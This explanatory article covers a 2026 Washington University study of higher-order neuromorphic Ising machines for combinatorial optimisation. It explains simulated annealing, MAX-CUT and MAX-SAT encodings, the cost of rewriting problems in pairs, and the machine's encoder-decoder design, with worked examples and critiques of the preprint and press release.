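# The 2026 Washington University study on building AI discovery machines

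## What is a "discovery machine", and what did the study propose?

"Discovery machine" is Washington University in St. Louis's name for a computer that searches an enormous but finite set of combinations for the best one, a task mathematicians call combinatorial optimisation. One example is choosing routes for a fleet of delivery vans. Adding up the length of one plan is easy, but there are too many possible plans to check them all. The university used the name in May 2026 to announce a paper in *Nature Communications* by Faiek Ahsan, a doctoral student, his supervisor Shantanu Chakrabartty and nine co-authors. The group had posted a preprint by Ahsan, Maiti and colleagues, *Higher-Order Neuromorphic Ising Machines*, on 24 June 2025.

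The eleven authors come from Washington University, the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, Heidelberg University, Johns Hopkins University and the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to IISc's *A Eureka machine that thinks like nature and explores what AI cannot*, the team emerged from two workshops for engineers who design brain-inspired hardware, one in Telluride, Colorado, and the other at IISc. Work on one class of test problems began while Ankita Nandi, a co-author from Bangalore, was a visiting scholar in St. Louis.

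### Inference, learning and discovery

WashU's May 2026 announcement, *How to build a discovery machine*, sorts AI machines into three categories and illustrates them with a Rubik's Cube. An inference machine applies what it has already learned. ChatGPT, for example, was trained on the steps for solving a cube and can list them within seconds. A learning machine has to work out the steps itself. A discovery machine has to find the fastest solution, even when there are trillions of possibilities.

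Chakrabartty had already discussed the cube in March 2025, when the group published its previous machine, NeuroSA. He called the cube easy because a person can memorise the steps and carry them out. He contrasted it with the "discovery" problem, where the solutions are new and unknown, as Ballard reported in *A neuro-quantum leap in finding optimal solutions*.

WashU's three categories are its own, not standard ones in computer science, and they describe tasks better than machines. The third task is combinatorial optimisation. WashU calls discovery machines the rarest of the three, but that could be true only of specialised hardware. Ordinary computers have run programs for combinatorial optimisation for decades, and simulated annealing, the study's main method, was named in 1983. The preprint covers two families of textbook problems, MAX-CUT and satisfiability, and the group did not test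 its machine on a cube.

### Why a computer cannot check every combination

The largest problems of the type called MAX-3SAT in the preprint consist of 250 yes/no choices. Each choice doubles the number of possible combinations, so there are 2²⁵⁰ of them, or about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years to check them all, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old.

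A problem can have a huge number of possible settings and still be easy to solve. The smallest test in the preprint is a set of ten equations in ten yes/no variables, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves even large sets of this kind quickly. No known method solves every case of MAX-CUT or MAX-SAT quickly, so a solver has to check a tiny fraction of the settings and choose them well.

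### Spins, energy and the trap of a local minimum

Physicists encountered a similar problem in magnetism. In the Ising model, each atom in a material has a spin that points either up or down, and the material's energy depends on how the spins line up. Engineers apply the same mathematics to problems outside magnetism. They replace each spin with a variable that equals +1 or −1 and represents one yes/no choice. The energy becomes a score, which they design so that better solutions have lower energy.

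The energy is a sum of interaction terms. Each term multiplies a few chosen spins together, and the product, written T_k for term number k, is always +1 or −1. Each term also has a weight, J_k, which sets how much it matters. With M terms in all, the general formula in the preprint is

E = −(J₁T₁ + J₂T₂ + … + J_M T_M).

Because of the minus sign, a term lowers the energy when the product of its spins has the same sign as its weight. The weights define the problem, and each setting of the spins is a candidate answer. A term's interaction order is the number of spins it contains. Second-order terms link two spins, and higher-order terms link three or more.

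Two spins are enough to show the difficulty. With one second-order term of weight 2 and a first-order term of weight 1 for each spin, the energy is E = −2s₁s₂ − s₁ − s₂, and the spins have four possible settings.

| First spin | Second spin | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −4 |
| +1 | −1 | +2 |
| −1 | +1 | +2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 |

The setting with both spins at +1 has the lowest energy, −4, so it is the ground state and the optimal solution. A search that starts with both spins at −1, changes one spin at a time and accepts only improvements would never reach it. Changing either spin raises the energy from 0 to 2, so the search stops where it started, even though changing both would give the optimal solution. A setting that no single change improves, but that is not the best, is a local minimum. A problem with 250 spins may have a great many of them.

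### MAX-CUT and MAX-SAT

MAX-CUT is the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Its uses include circuit design and computer vision, according to the 2022 review *Ising machines* by Mohseni, McMahon and Byrnes.

In the spin version of the problem, each node has a spin of +1 if it is in one group and −1 if it is in the other, and each link has a second-order term with weight −1. A link between the groups then contributes −1 to the energy, and a link within a group contributes +1. The number of cut links is half the difference between the total number of links and the energy, so the lowest energy gives the largest cut.

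On a triangle, the energy is s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁. If all three nodes share a group, the energy is 3 and the cut is zero. If one node is in a different group from the other two, the energy is −1 and the cut is two. No setting cuts all three links, because at least two of the nodes must share a group. Six of the eight settings have the lowest energy, so a ground state need not be unique. A triangle is easy to work out by hand, but one of the networks in the preprint has 800 nodes and 4,661 links.

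A MAX-SAT problem consists of true/false variables and a list of conditions on them, called clauses. In MAX-3SAT, each clause lists a value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one variable has its listed value. For example, of the eight ways to set x, y and z, the clause "x is true, or y is true, or z is false" fails only when x and y are false and z is true. The goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible at once, which is hard because the same variable appears in many clauses, and a value that satisfies some can leave others unsatisfied.

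Setting each variable by coin toss satisfies seven in eight clauses on average, or about 932 of the 1,065 clauses in the preprint's largest MAX-3SAT problems. The baseline for a solver's percentage of satisfied clauses is therefore 87.5%, not zero, and nearly all the difficulty is in satisfying the last few clauses.

With +1 for true and −1 for false, the expression (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 + z)/8 equals 1 when the example clause fails and 0 in the other seven cases. Adding one such penalty per clause gives an energy equal to the number of failed clauses. Expanding the expression gives terms with single spins, pairs of spins, and the product of all three, xyz. A three-variable clause therefore adds a third-order term, whereas a link in MAX-CUT needs at most a pair.

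### Ising machines

An Ising machine is hardware, or an algorithm, that searches for low-energy settings of spins. Mohseni and colleagues include machines that find only approximate ground states, since a good answer is enough for many applications. Such a machine is attractive because any problem in the class NP, which contains the yes/no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, can be translated into an Ising problem of manageable size. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, the number of spins is the square of the number of cities, so 50 cities require 2,500 spins.

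Engineers have built these machines in very different ways:

- Quantum annealers, which the company D-Wave sells, represent spins by quantum bits. They work only at extremely low temperatures, and *A detailed algorithmic study on a reuse-aware, near memory, all-digital Ising machine* (2026) counts the cost of cooling against them.
- Optical machines represent a spin by the phase of light, that is, by where a light wave stands in its cycle.
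- Oscillator machines use electronic circuits that swing back and forth. Coupling pushes each circuit to swing either in step with a reference signal or exactly out of step with it, and these two states stand for +1 and −1.
- Digital machines store spins as ordinary bits and work out each change by arithmetic.

The first three kinds rely largely on physics to settle towards low energy, much as a ball rolls downhill. A digital machine's circuits have to calculate every step. *A CMOS-compatible Ising Machine with Bistable Nodes* (2020) therefore classifies digital designs of this sort separately, as "accelerated simulated annealers". The machine in the Washington University study is digital. The researchers ran it as a program on a conventional processor and as a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose digital circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture.

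Machines of 2026 vary widely in size. According to GeekRadar's *A 96-variable chip tackles a network puzzle by letting its voltages settle* (2026), researchers in Hong Kong and Zhejiang reported on 3 December a chip that handles MAX-CUT with 96 variables at room temperature, without a digital processor stepping through the calculation. Camsari (2026), in *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, describes a network of FPGAs that acts as one digital machine with a million spins and makes over a trillion updates per second. When these chips exchange their boundary values too rarely, the energy still falls, but more slowly than on a single undivided machine.

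As Prova, Cilasun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards higher order oscillatory Ising machines*, most Ising machines support only interactions between pairs of spins, so users must first translate a satisfiability problem into pairwise form, which usually adds variables.

### Simulated annealing

On any hardware, the search needs a way to escape local minima. Simulated annealing escapes them by occasionally accepting a worse solution. The name comes from metalworking, where heating a metal and cooling it slowly lets its atoms settle into an orderly, low-energy arrangement. In the algorithm, "temperature" is a number, T, that controls how readily the search accepts a worse solution.

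At each step, the algorithm picks a spin and computes ΔE, how much the energy would change if that spin flipped from +1 to −1 or back. If the energy would fall or stay the same, the spin flips. If the energy would rise, the spin flips with probability exp(−ΔE/T), where exp is the exponential function. To do this, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flips the spin if the number is smaller than this probability. T gradually falls over the run.

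In the two-spin example, the energy is 0 when both spins are at −1, and flipping either one raises it by 2. At T = 2, the probability of accepting that move is exp(−1), or about 37%. It falls to about 14% at T = 1 and about one in 3,000 at T = 0.25. Once one spin has flipped, flipping the other lowers the energy from 2 to −4, which the rule always allows, so the search escapes the local minimum.

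The search could also climb out of the ground state, but that climb is higher, from −4 to 2. At T = 1 the rule accepts such a move only about once in 400 tries, so the search is about 55 times as likely to leave the poor setting as the best one. Cooling increases this ratio but also makes every escape rarer. Cooling too fast can leave the search stuck in a local minimum, while cooling very slowly takes a very long time. No single cooling schedule suits every problem.

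Simulated annealing is a classical method that any laptop can run, though WashU mistakenly describes it as a way to do quantum computing. Mohseni and colleagues list it as classical annealing, separate from quantum annealing, and call it one of the most popular optimisation algorithms. Designers of dedicated hardware want the same gradual cooling. *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* lists it as one of three requirements for a practical machine and adds that it should not depend on control circuits that use a lot of power.

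### What "neuromorphic" means here

Neuromorphic engineers model computer hardware on the nervous system. The basic unit is an artificial neuron that adds up its incoming signals and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. Many designs also keep memory and computation in one place, whereas a conventional computer uses energy and time moving data between separate components. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* gives the example of BrainScaleS-2, a chip with spiking neurons built into its hardware, where the connections between neurons both store information and compute with it.

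Spiking units suit simulated annealing because its acceptance rule can be expressed as a threshold. A machine can draw a random threshold and flip a spin whenever the energy change, ΔE, lies below it, which is equivalent to calculating an acceptance probability and then drawing a random number. The threshold often allows large rises in energy at high temperatures, but seldom more than tiny ones at low temperatures. A neuron can make this comparison directly, since its inputs add up to a measure of the energy change, noise moves its threshold, and a spike signals a flip. NeuroSA already worked this way, using pairs of neurons to reproduce the annealing process, according to the abstract in UC Santa Cruz's *ON-OFF neuromorphic ISING machines using Fowler-Nordheim annealers*. But it was a second-order machine, so it could handle a MAX-3SAT problem only after the problem had been rewritten as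 interactions between pairs of variables.

### The proposal

Ahsan and colleagues propose a neuromorphic Ising machine that handles terms of three or more spins directly, using a fixed two-stage network that tracks the value of every term. A Fowler-Nordheim annealer drives the search by supplying randomness, and its temperature falls like the voltage in a device that leaks electrons by quantum tunnelling.

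## Why is it costly to rewrite a problem in pairs of variables?

Rewriting a problem in pairs of variables adds auxiliary spins, which don't represent anything in the original problem. The machine then has to search more settings and store more connections. Engineers call this rewriting quadratization, because an expression is quadratic when its products contain at most two variables. In the June 2025 preprint, which is the source of the group's figures below, quadratization increases the largest MAX-3SAT problems from 250 spins to 1,315.

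### Why most hardware handles only pairs

A resistor, a capacitor or a wire has two ends, so it can link two spins, and the strength of the link can represent the weight of their interaction. The machine in *Intrinsic annealing in a hybrid memristor-magnetic tunnel junction Ising machine* stores its weights in a grid of memristors, which are resistors with adjustable resistance. Each memristor sits where a row crosses a column, so it links two spins.

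Pairs also make it easy to work out whether a spin should flip. The machine multiplies each neighbour's value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With a third-order term, it would first have to multiply two neighbours' values, which a plain resistor cannot do.

The number of possible interactions is another obstacle. Among 250 spins there are 31,125 possible pairs but 2,573,000 possible triples, so hardware with a place for every triple would be enormous. *Reduction of interaction order in hard combinatorial optimization* (2025) gives this growth as the reason higher-order models have received less attention. Real problems use only a small fraction of the possible interactions, but a general-purpose machine must be able to accept any of them.

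### Where products of three or more spins come from

SAT clauses are one source of terms with more than two variables. The penalty for a three-variable clause in *How to Incorporate Higher-order Interactions in Analog Ising Machines* (2025) contains a third-order term. A seven-variable clause likewise produces a seventh-order term.

Parity problems produce such products even more directly. A parity, or XOR, equation specifies whether the number of 1s among certain bits is even or odd. Error-correcting codes use these equations to detect damaged data. If a spin of −1 represents a 1 and a spin of +1 represents a 0, the product of the spins is +1 when the number of 1s is even and −1 when it is odd. An equation in three bits is then a single third-order term.

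Rewriting a product of three spins in terms of pairs requires at least one extra spin, because no choice of weights on the original three can reproduce it. The product is +1 in four of the eight possible settings. Across those four, each spin is +1 twice and −1 twice, and so is the product of each pair, so every first-order and second-order term averages zero. The same is true of the other four settings. Both groups therefore have the same average energy, so the settings in one group cannot all have lower energy than those in the other.

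### Rewriting one product

Ahsan and colleagues replace each third-order term with a "gadget", a small standard expression, which they take from a 2016 paper by Chancellor and colleagues. To reward settings where s₁s₂s₃ is +1, the gadget adds an auxiliary spin, a, and the machine maximises

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁) − 2a + 2a(s₁ + s₂ + s₃).

The expression contains six pairs: three among the original spins and three linking an original spin to the auxiliary. It also has four first-order terms. The 2022 preprint of *Efficient Optimization with Higher-Order Ising Machines* gives the same count for an XOR equation. The table shows the gadget's value for every kind of setting.

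| Original spins | Product | Value if a = +1 | Value if a = −1 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three +1 | +1 | 4 | −4 | 4 |
| One +1, two −1 | +1 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two +1, one −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three −1 | −1 | −14 | 2 | 2 |

With the better choice of a, the value is 4 when the product is +1 and 2 when it is −1, so the maximum is always the product plus 3. Adding a constant does not change which settings are best, so the gadget has the same best settings as the original term.

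This works only for terms with positive weight. For an equation that requires a product of −1, the preprint's formula puts a minus sign in front of the whole gadget, which gives the wrong answer. The machine would set a to make the gadget as small as possible. Settings with a product of +1, which break the equation, would then score 4, while the three settings with two spins at +1 and one at −1, which satisfy it, would score only −2. Replacing s₁, s₂ and s₃ with their opposites inside the gadget and leaving out the minus sign fixes the error.

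The problem does not affect the preprint's MAX-3SAT comparison, which uses a different gadget. If each s is +1 when its variable has the value listed in the clause, that gadget is

(a + 1)(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₁) − a.

The gadget for a three-variable clause has a maximum over a of 2 when the clause is satisfied and −2 when it fails. Like the parity gadget, it needs one auxiliary spin and six pairs, but it adds fewer terms. A parity equation goes from one term to ten, while a three-variable clause already has seven terms when multiplied out, three of them pairs, and ends up with ten.

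### What the extra spins do to the search

Each auxiliary spin doubles the number of settings. The preprint's ten-equation parity problem grows from 10 spins to 20, which raises the number of settings from 1,024 to 1,048,576. For hard MAX-3SAT problems with N variables, *Augmented Electronic Ising Machine as an Effective SAT Solver* (2023) estimates that the number of spins roughly quintuples, which raises the number of settings from 2ᴺ to about 2⁵ᴺ.

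The problem is less difficult than the size of the search space suggests, because the original spins directly determine the best value of each auxiliary spin. But the machine does not have those values in advance, and an auxiliary spin with an outdated value can hinder the search.

In the parity gadget, for example, suppose all three original spins and the auxiliary are at +1, for a value of 4, and the second spin flips, which lowers the value to 2. In the original third-order version, flipping any of the three spins would bring the product back to +1, and two of those flips lead to a new solution. In the paired version, with the auxiliary still at +1, only flipping the second spin back improves the value. Flipping either of the other two original spins would lower it to −4. To reach a new solution without that drop, the search has to flip the auxiliary first, which does not improve the value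 by itself.

The weights also become harder to store. Every term in the ten-equation problem has a weight of +1 or −1. The gadget has weights of size 1 and 2, and they add up where equations share spins. Hardware for the paired version therefore has to represent a wider range of weights, with more precision.

Experimental evidence suggests that avoiding this rewriting helps. In *Augmented Electronic Ising Machine as an Effective SAT Solver*, simulated annealing does better on the cubic versions of SAT problems than on the quadratic versions. Prova and colleagues report that direct support for higher-order interactions made their oscillator design up to four times as fast, with no loss of accuracy.

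### How the cost grows with interaction order

Ahsan and colleagues estimated how many auxiliary spins quadratization requires for MAX-SAT problems with clauses of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 variables, using ten problems of each order. The third-order problems came from SATLIB, a public library of test problems, and those of orders 5 and 7 came from the 2018 SAT Competition. The group generated those of orders 9 and 11 at random. They assumed one auxiliary spin per clause at order 3 and k per clause at each higher order k, which gives the following totals.

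| Order | Variables | Clauses | Clauses per variable | Spins after rewriting | Growth in spins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 250 | 1,065 | 4.3 | 1,315 | 5.3 times |
| 5 | 250 | 5,279 | 21 | 26,645 | 107 times |
| 7 | 120 | 10,535 | 88 | 73,865 | 616 times |
| 9 | 75 | 26,553 | 354 | 239,052 | 3,187 times |
| 11 | 50 | 70,936 | 1,419 | 780,346 | 15,607 times |

The preprint describes this growth as exponential, which is correct for these problems, but the main cause is the number of clauses per variable, which rises 333-fold between orders 3 and 11. The gadget contributes less, since the number of auxiliary spins per clause rises 11-fold over the same range.

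The number of clauses rises because longer clauses are easier to satisfy. A clause with k variables rules out only one in 2ᵏ of the settings, so a random problem needs many such clauses before it becomes hard. The hardest problems lie near the point where adding clauses leaves no solutions. With N variables and M clauses, the average number of solutions is 2ᴺ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ)ᴹ, which falls to one at about 2ᵏ ln 2 (roughly 0.69 × 2ᵏ) clauses per variable. The formula the group used for orders 9 and 11 subtracts a small correction from this figure.

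A practical problem with long clauses may have far fewer clauses. With 120 variables and 500 seven-variable clauses, for example, the same method would give 3,620 spins instead of 73,865.

Nor is k auxiliary spins per clause the minimum. Prova and colleagues note that the number depends on the mathematical formulation. For a four-variable clause, one is enough. Let f be the number of variables that do not have their listed value, and let w be an auxiliary variable equal to 0 or 1. The smaller of the two possible values of

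f(f − 1)/2 + w(3 − 2f)

is 1 when f is 4, so that the clause fails, and 0 in every other case. The first part simply counts pairs of variables with the wrong value, so nothing here goes beyond second order.

Terms can also share auxiliary variables. *Constrained Higher-Order Binary Optimization for Wireless Communications Systems Using Ising Machines* (2025) describes an algorithm that looks for pairs of variables shared by many higher-order terms, which can greatly reduce the number of auxiliaries. It finds that dense problems still tend to need many auxiliaries, but that quadratization may remain the better choice for large, sparse problems. The preprint's figures therefore apply to one rewriting method on problems with very many clauses, and a better method would lower them.

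### Do the direct method's resources depend on the order?

The preprint's abstract describes the direct method as "maintaining resource complexity independent of interaction order". According to its discussion section, the resources always scale as O(n²), in proportion to the square of the number of spins, n.

The machine needs a table that records which spins belong to each interaction term, with one row per term and one column per spin. If the total numbers of spins and terms are fixed, adding a spin to a term changes a 0 in the table to a 1 and leaves the table the same size. This design suits parity problems well, since each equation is a single term however many bits it contains.

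For SAT problems, the number of terms is not fixed. Multiplying out each clause, as in the preprint's supplement, can produce one term for every non-empty combination of its k variables, or 2ᵏ − 1 terms. That is 7 terms at order 3, 127 at order 7 and 2,047 at order 11. Terms from different clauses merge if they contain the same spins, but the order-7 problems could still have up to 962,000 terms. With 120 columns, the table would have about 115 million entries, whereas n² is 14,400.

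The O(n²) claim can still be correct for a fixed order k. Hard random problems of a given order have a fixed number of clauses per variable, so doubling the number of variables roughly doubles both the rows and the columns. But the multiplier in front of n² grows quickly with the order. For large problems it is roughly 4ᵏ ln 2, because the number of clauses per variable and the number of terms per clause both grow like 2ᵏ.

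The direct method still needs a smaller table when full tables are compared, as they are in the preprint. The paired version's table has a row and a column for every spin, including the auxiliaries. At order 3 it has about 1.7 million entries, against at most 1.1 million for the direct version. At order 7 it has about 5.5 billion, at least 47 times as many as the direct version.

Almost all of those 5.5 billion entries are zeros, however, and a well-designed machine would not store them. *Hardware Acceleration of Stochastic Neural Networks* makes the same point about Ising hardware generally, noting that wiring every spin to every other takes resources in proportion to N², although real problems are usually sparse. The group's own design also leaves out zeros. The preprint gives the resources for one stage of this sparse version as the number of terms multiplied by the interaction order,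 so they do depend on the order.

Counting only the connections in use can reverse the result. A seven-variable clause with seven auxiliary spins has at most 91 pairs among its 14 spins, compared with up to 127 terms in the direct version. At order 11, the limits are 231 pairs and 2,047 terms. Even after merging, the direct version of the order-11 problems has roughly 50 million terms, while the paired version has at most 16.4 million couplings. The direct method's clear advantage is that it needs 50 spins instead of 780,346.

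Other direct methods can avoid this growth in the number of terms. In *Efficient optimization with higher-order Ising machines*, Bybee, Kleyko and colleagues (2023) report needing fewer spins and connections for SAT problems. Their 2022 preprint leaves the product of factors unexpanded, so each clause remains a single interaction. Ahsan and colleagues' network cannot store a clause in that form because it relies on every term changing sign whenever one of its spins flips. A product of spins always changes sign in this way, but a clause often stays satisfied when one of its variables changes.

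## How does the machine search without breaking the problem into pairs?

Ahsan and colleagues propose a machine that stores the current value of every interaction term and uses them to work out which spin to flip. When a spin flips, every term that contains it changes sign, whether the term has two spins or eleven. The same operation therefore works for every interaction order, and the problem needs no auxiliary spins.

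### What one flip does to the energy

In the table of spins and terms, which the group calls H, the entry H_ki is 1 if term k contains spin i, and 0 if it does not. With Σ for a sum over all the terms, the energy is

E = −Σ J_k T_k,

where J_k is again the weight of term k and T_k is its output.

Suppose spin i flips. In each term that contains it, exactly one factor of the product changes sign, so the output goes from T_k to −T_k. The term's contribution to the energy goes from −J_k T_k to +J_k T_k, which is a change of 2J_k T_k. Terms without the spin stay as they were. Adding up the changes gives

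ΔE_i = 2 Σ H_ki J_k T_k.

The factor H_ki limits the sum to the terms that contain spin i. Flipping the spin lowers the energy if the sum is negative and raises it if the sum is positive.

The formula contains the outputs of the terms but no separate spin values, so the machine never has to multiply spins together during the search. It also does not have to multiply by the weights, because each output is +1 or −1 and a circuit adds or subtracts the weight. In G15, the preprint's 800-node MAX-CUT network, a node has about 12 links on average, so a typical sum has about 12 entries.

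The preprint contrasts this with calculating the energy change from the spins themselves, where the work grows as nᵖ for n spins and interaction order p. That figure assumes the problem contains every possible term. In a sparse problem, a program that stored only spins would also need to check only the terms containing the spin in question, multiplying at most p values for each. Storing the outputs avoids those multiplications and so reduces the work by a factor of roughly p, but it takes more memory because the machine has to hold 4,661 outputs for G15 instead of 800 spins.

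### One cycle of the search

Each cycle has three stages. First, the encoder adds up the weighted term outputs for each spin, which gives the sum in the formula above. Next, each spin's single latent neuron compares that sum with a noisy threshold and fires if the sum is lower. Finally, the decoder reverses the output of every term that contains the spin whose neuron fired. The new outputs are the input to the next cycle.

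As in NeuroSA, the noisy threshold implements the acceptance rule of simulated annealing. Noise from the annealer raises the threshold above zero by a random amount that tends to shrink as the temperature falls.

That description follows the derivation in the preprint. The preprint's pseudocode lacks a minus sign, which makes the threshold negative on average. A machine that followed the pseudocode literally would reject some small improvements and accept fewer worsening moves, or none.

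The decoder has one neuron per term, and each works like a light switch, changing state whenever a signal arrives. Standard artificial neurons do not do this, so Ahsan and colleagues show how to build the switch from two of them. An ON neuron fires if the output is currently −1 and raises it to +1, and an OFF neuron fires if the output is currently +1 and lowers it to −1. The decoder also has its own fixed threshold, which keeps small fluctuations from reversing an output in analogue hardware, where the signals from the latent neurons would not be clean zeros and ones.

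### A worked step

A problem with four spins and three terms is small enough to follow by hand. The terms are s₁s₂s₃ with weight +1, s₂s₃s₄ with weight −1, and s₁s₄ with weight −1. The search starts with the third spin at −1 and the others at +1. The middle four columns of the table are the matrix H.

| Term | Weight | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Output at the start | Output after s₁ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
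| s₁s₂s₃ | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| s₂s₃s₄ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| s₁s₄ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

Multiplying each output at the start by its weight gives −1, +1 and −1. These add up to −1, so the energy is +1.

The encoder now adds up the weighted outputs for each spin. The first spin is in s₁s₂s₃ and s₁s₄, so its sum is −1 − 1 = −2. The second and third spins are both in s₁s₂s₃ and s₂s₃s₄, and their sums are −1 + 1 = 0. The fourth spin is in s₂s₃s₄ and s₁s₄, and its sum is also 0. Flipping the first spin would change the energy by 2 × (−2) = −4, and flipping any of the others would leave it the same.

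With the threshold at zero, only the first latent neuron fires. The decoder reverses the outputs of s₁s₂s₃ and s₁s₄ and leaves s₂s₃s₄ unchanged. All three outputs now have the same sign as their weights, so the energy is −3. Three terms of this size can't give a lower energy, so this is a ground state. The sum for each of the four spins is now +2, and flipping any one spin would raise the energy by 4.

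The example also shows why the machine flips spins instead of changing term outputs one at a time. Multiplying s₁s₂s₃ by s₂s₃s₄ gives s₁s₄, because s₂ and s₃ each appear twice and cancel. The third output is therefore always the product of the other two, so only four of the eight combinations of outputs can occur. A search that changed one output at a time would keep producing combinations that no setting of the spins can give, while flipping a spin always produces a possible combination.

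The pseudocode in the preprint ends by returning the term outputs, so a user still has to recover the spins, which is usually easy. In a MAX-CUT problem, the outputs show which linked nodes are in different groups, and that is the answer. A MAX-3SAT problem normally has first-order terms, whose outputs are the spins themselves. In other problems, the machine can count how often each spin has flipped since the start.

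### What "autoencoder" means here

An ordinary autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data. Its first half turns an input, such as a photograph, into a short code in a narrow middle layer, and its second half rebuilds the input from that code. A training program uses many examples to adjust the strengths of the network's connections until the rebuilt versions closely match the originals.

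Ahsan and colleagues call their network an autoencoder because of its shape, which goes from many term outputs to fewer latent neurons and back to the term outputs. The network isn't trained, because the problem fixes every connection. The encoder uses H with the weights included, and the decoder uses H without them. To solve a different problem, a user loads a different table.

The middle layer outputs a list of which spins to flip, not a compressed copy of the input. In the one-at-a-time version, this list contains at most a single 1 among zeros. The decoder could not rebuild thousands of term outputs from this list alone. It can produce the new outputs only because each of its neurons still holds its old output.

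WashU's announcement differs from the preprint. It describes an autoencoder as a technique that compresses large streams of data, and adds that the machine can "keep repeating the compression process until its predictions are accurate". This is closer to how an ordinary autoencoder is trained than to the design in the preprint, which has no stream of data and makes no predictions. The machine instead repeats the cycle of sums, thresholds and flips. IISc's description of the autoencoder as searching for a solution is closer to the preprint.

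The middle layer does not have to be narrower than the outer ones. The preprint states that there are fewer spins than terms, and this is true of its larger tests. G15 has almost six times as many terms as spins, and the largest MAX-3SAT problems, with 250 spins, can have up to 4,510 terms. But the first test has ten spins and ten terms, so its middle layer is as wide as the outer ones, and the worked example has more spins than terms. The formula for the energy change holds in all these cases.

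### Why only one spin flips at a time

The formula gives the effect of a single flip. In the worked example, flipping the first spin lowers the energy by 4 and flipping the fourth leaves it the same, but flipping both leaves the energy at +1 instead of lowering it by 4. This is because the term s₁s₄ contains both spins, so the two sign changes cancel and the term keeps the wrong output.

Simultaneous flips can also make the search oscillate. Suppose two linked nodes in a MAX-CUT problem are in the same group and have no other links. Moving either one to the other group would cut the link. If both move at once, they end up together again, and in the next cycle both move back. Aadit, Grimaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Massively Parallel Probabilistic Computing with Sparse Ising Machines*, cite such oscillations as the reason connected spins have to update one after the other.

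Simultaneous flips can also cause errors in the decoder. If it reversed an output whenever any signal arrived, it would reverse s₁s₄ when both spins flipped, even though their product stays the same. The three outputs would then be +1, +1 and −1, which no setting of the four spins can produce, and the machine would calculate with the wrong energy from then on. The full rule in the preprint avoids this by counting the flips and reversing an output only if an odd number of its spins flip. The simpler version in the algorithm leaves out the count, which is safe only if no two spins in the same term flip in the same step.

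Finding the best group of spins to flip would itself be a combinatorial problem, so the basic design flips one spin at a time. For hardware without a shared clock, Ahsan and colleagues propose a random gate on each latent neuron that blocks it most of the time. Because the gates are independent, they make collisions less likely but cannot rule them out. For example, if each of 800 gates had a 1 in 800 chance of opening at each step, two or more would be open in about 26% of steps, and none would be open in about 37%. Opening the gates less often would reduce collisions but leave the machine idle for longer.

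On ordinary processors and clocked chips, the group replaces the gates with an arbiter. All the latent neurons compare their sums with their thresholds at once, and the arbiter picks one of the active neurons at random. In the worked example, a threshold slightly above zero would make all four neurons active, since three of the sums are 0. The arbiter would then pick the first spin one time in four. If it picked the second spin, the energy would stay at +1 and the sum for the fourth spin would become −2, so the search would still be one flip away from a ground state.

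The arbiter matters most late in a run, when nearly every flip would raise the energy. Suppose each of 800 neurons has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being active. Textbook simulated annealing tries one spin per step, so it would flip a spin in 0.1% of steps. Testing all 800 in parallel produces at least one active neuron in about 55% of steps. The preprint calls this "rejection-free sampling" and notes that Fujitsu's Digital Annealer optimisation hardware uses it too. The name is not quite accurate, since a step with no active neuron still changes nothing. The method also differs slightly from textbook simulated annealing, because a spin's chance of flipping depends on how many other neurons are active.

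### Updating many spins at once

An arbiter tests all the spins in parallel but discards every flip except one, including some that would have been safe to make. If two spins never appear in the same term, flipping one does not affect the sum for the other, so both can flip in the same step and their energy changes add up.

Graph colouring sorts the spins into groups that can safely be updated together. It links any two spins that share a term, then gives each spin a colour so that linked spins have different colours. The machine goes through the colours in turn, updating all the spins of one colour in a single step. The average number of spins updated per step is the total number of spins divided by the number of colours. In *Accelerating Distributed Digital Ising Machines*, Wu, Alswaidan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the number of colours as the central design quantity for this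 kind of machine.

Finding the smallest possible number of colours is itself a hard problem, so Ahsan and colleagues follow Aadit and colleagues in using DSATUR, a fast method from 1979. DSATUR is greedy, meaning that it never changes an earlier choice. At each step it takes the uncoloured spin whose neighbours already have the most different colours, since this spin has the fewest options left. It gives the spin a colour that none of its neighbours has, and adds a new colour only if it must. It may use a few more colours than necessary, which makes the updates less parallel but still correct.

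For G15, DSATUR finds a colouring with seven colours, so on average about 114 of the 800 spins can update together. The preprint wrongly describes this network as planar, meaning it could be drawn on paper without any links crossing. A planar network with 800 nodes has at most 2,394 links, and G15 has 4,661. If G15 were planar, four colours would be enough.

A counter on the group's FPGA moves to the next colour at every clock tick. A full pass over G15 takes seven ticks, or 70 nanoseconds at the chip's 100 MHz. Each colour counts as one step of the cooling schedule, so the temperature falls at the same rate per step as in the version without colouring. In the preprint's comparison on G15, colouring helped mainly in the early, hot part of the run.

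Colouring was already an established technique for Ising machines. Aadit and colleagues built an FPGA machine for second-order problems that gives each colour its own clock signal, slightly offset from the others. One of their networks, which factors a 32-bit number, has 784 spins and needs five colours. In *All-to-all reconfigurability with sparse and higher-order Ising machines* (2024), Nikhar, Kannan and colleagues also used colouring to update spins in parallel on an FPGA, and they implemented higher-order interactions. On parity problems, the higher-order version was faster by a constant factor, but its running time grew with problem size in the same way.

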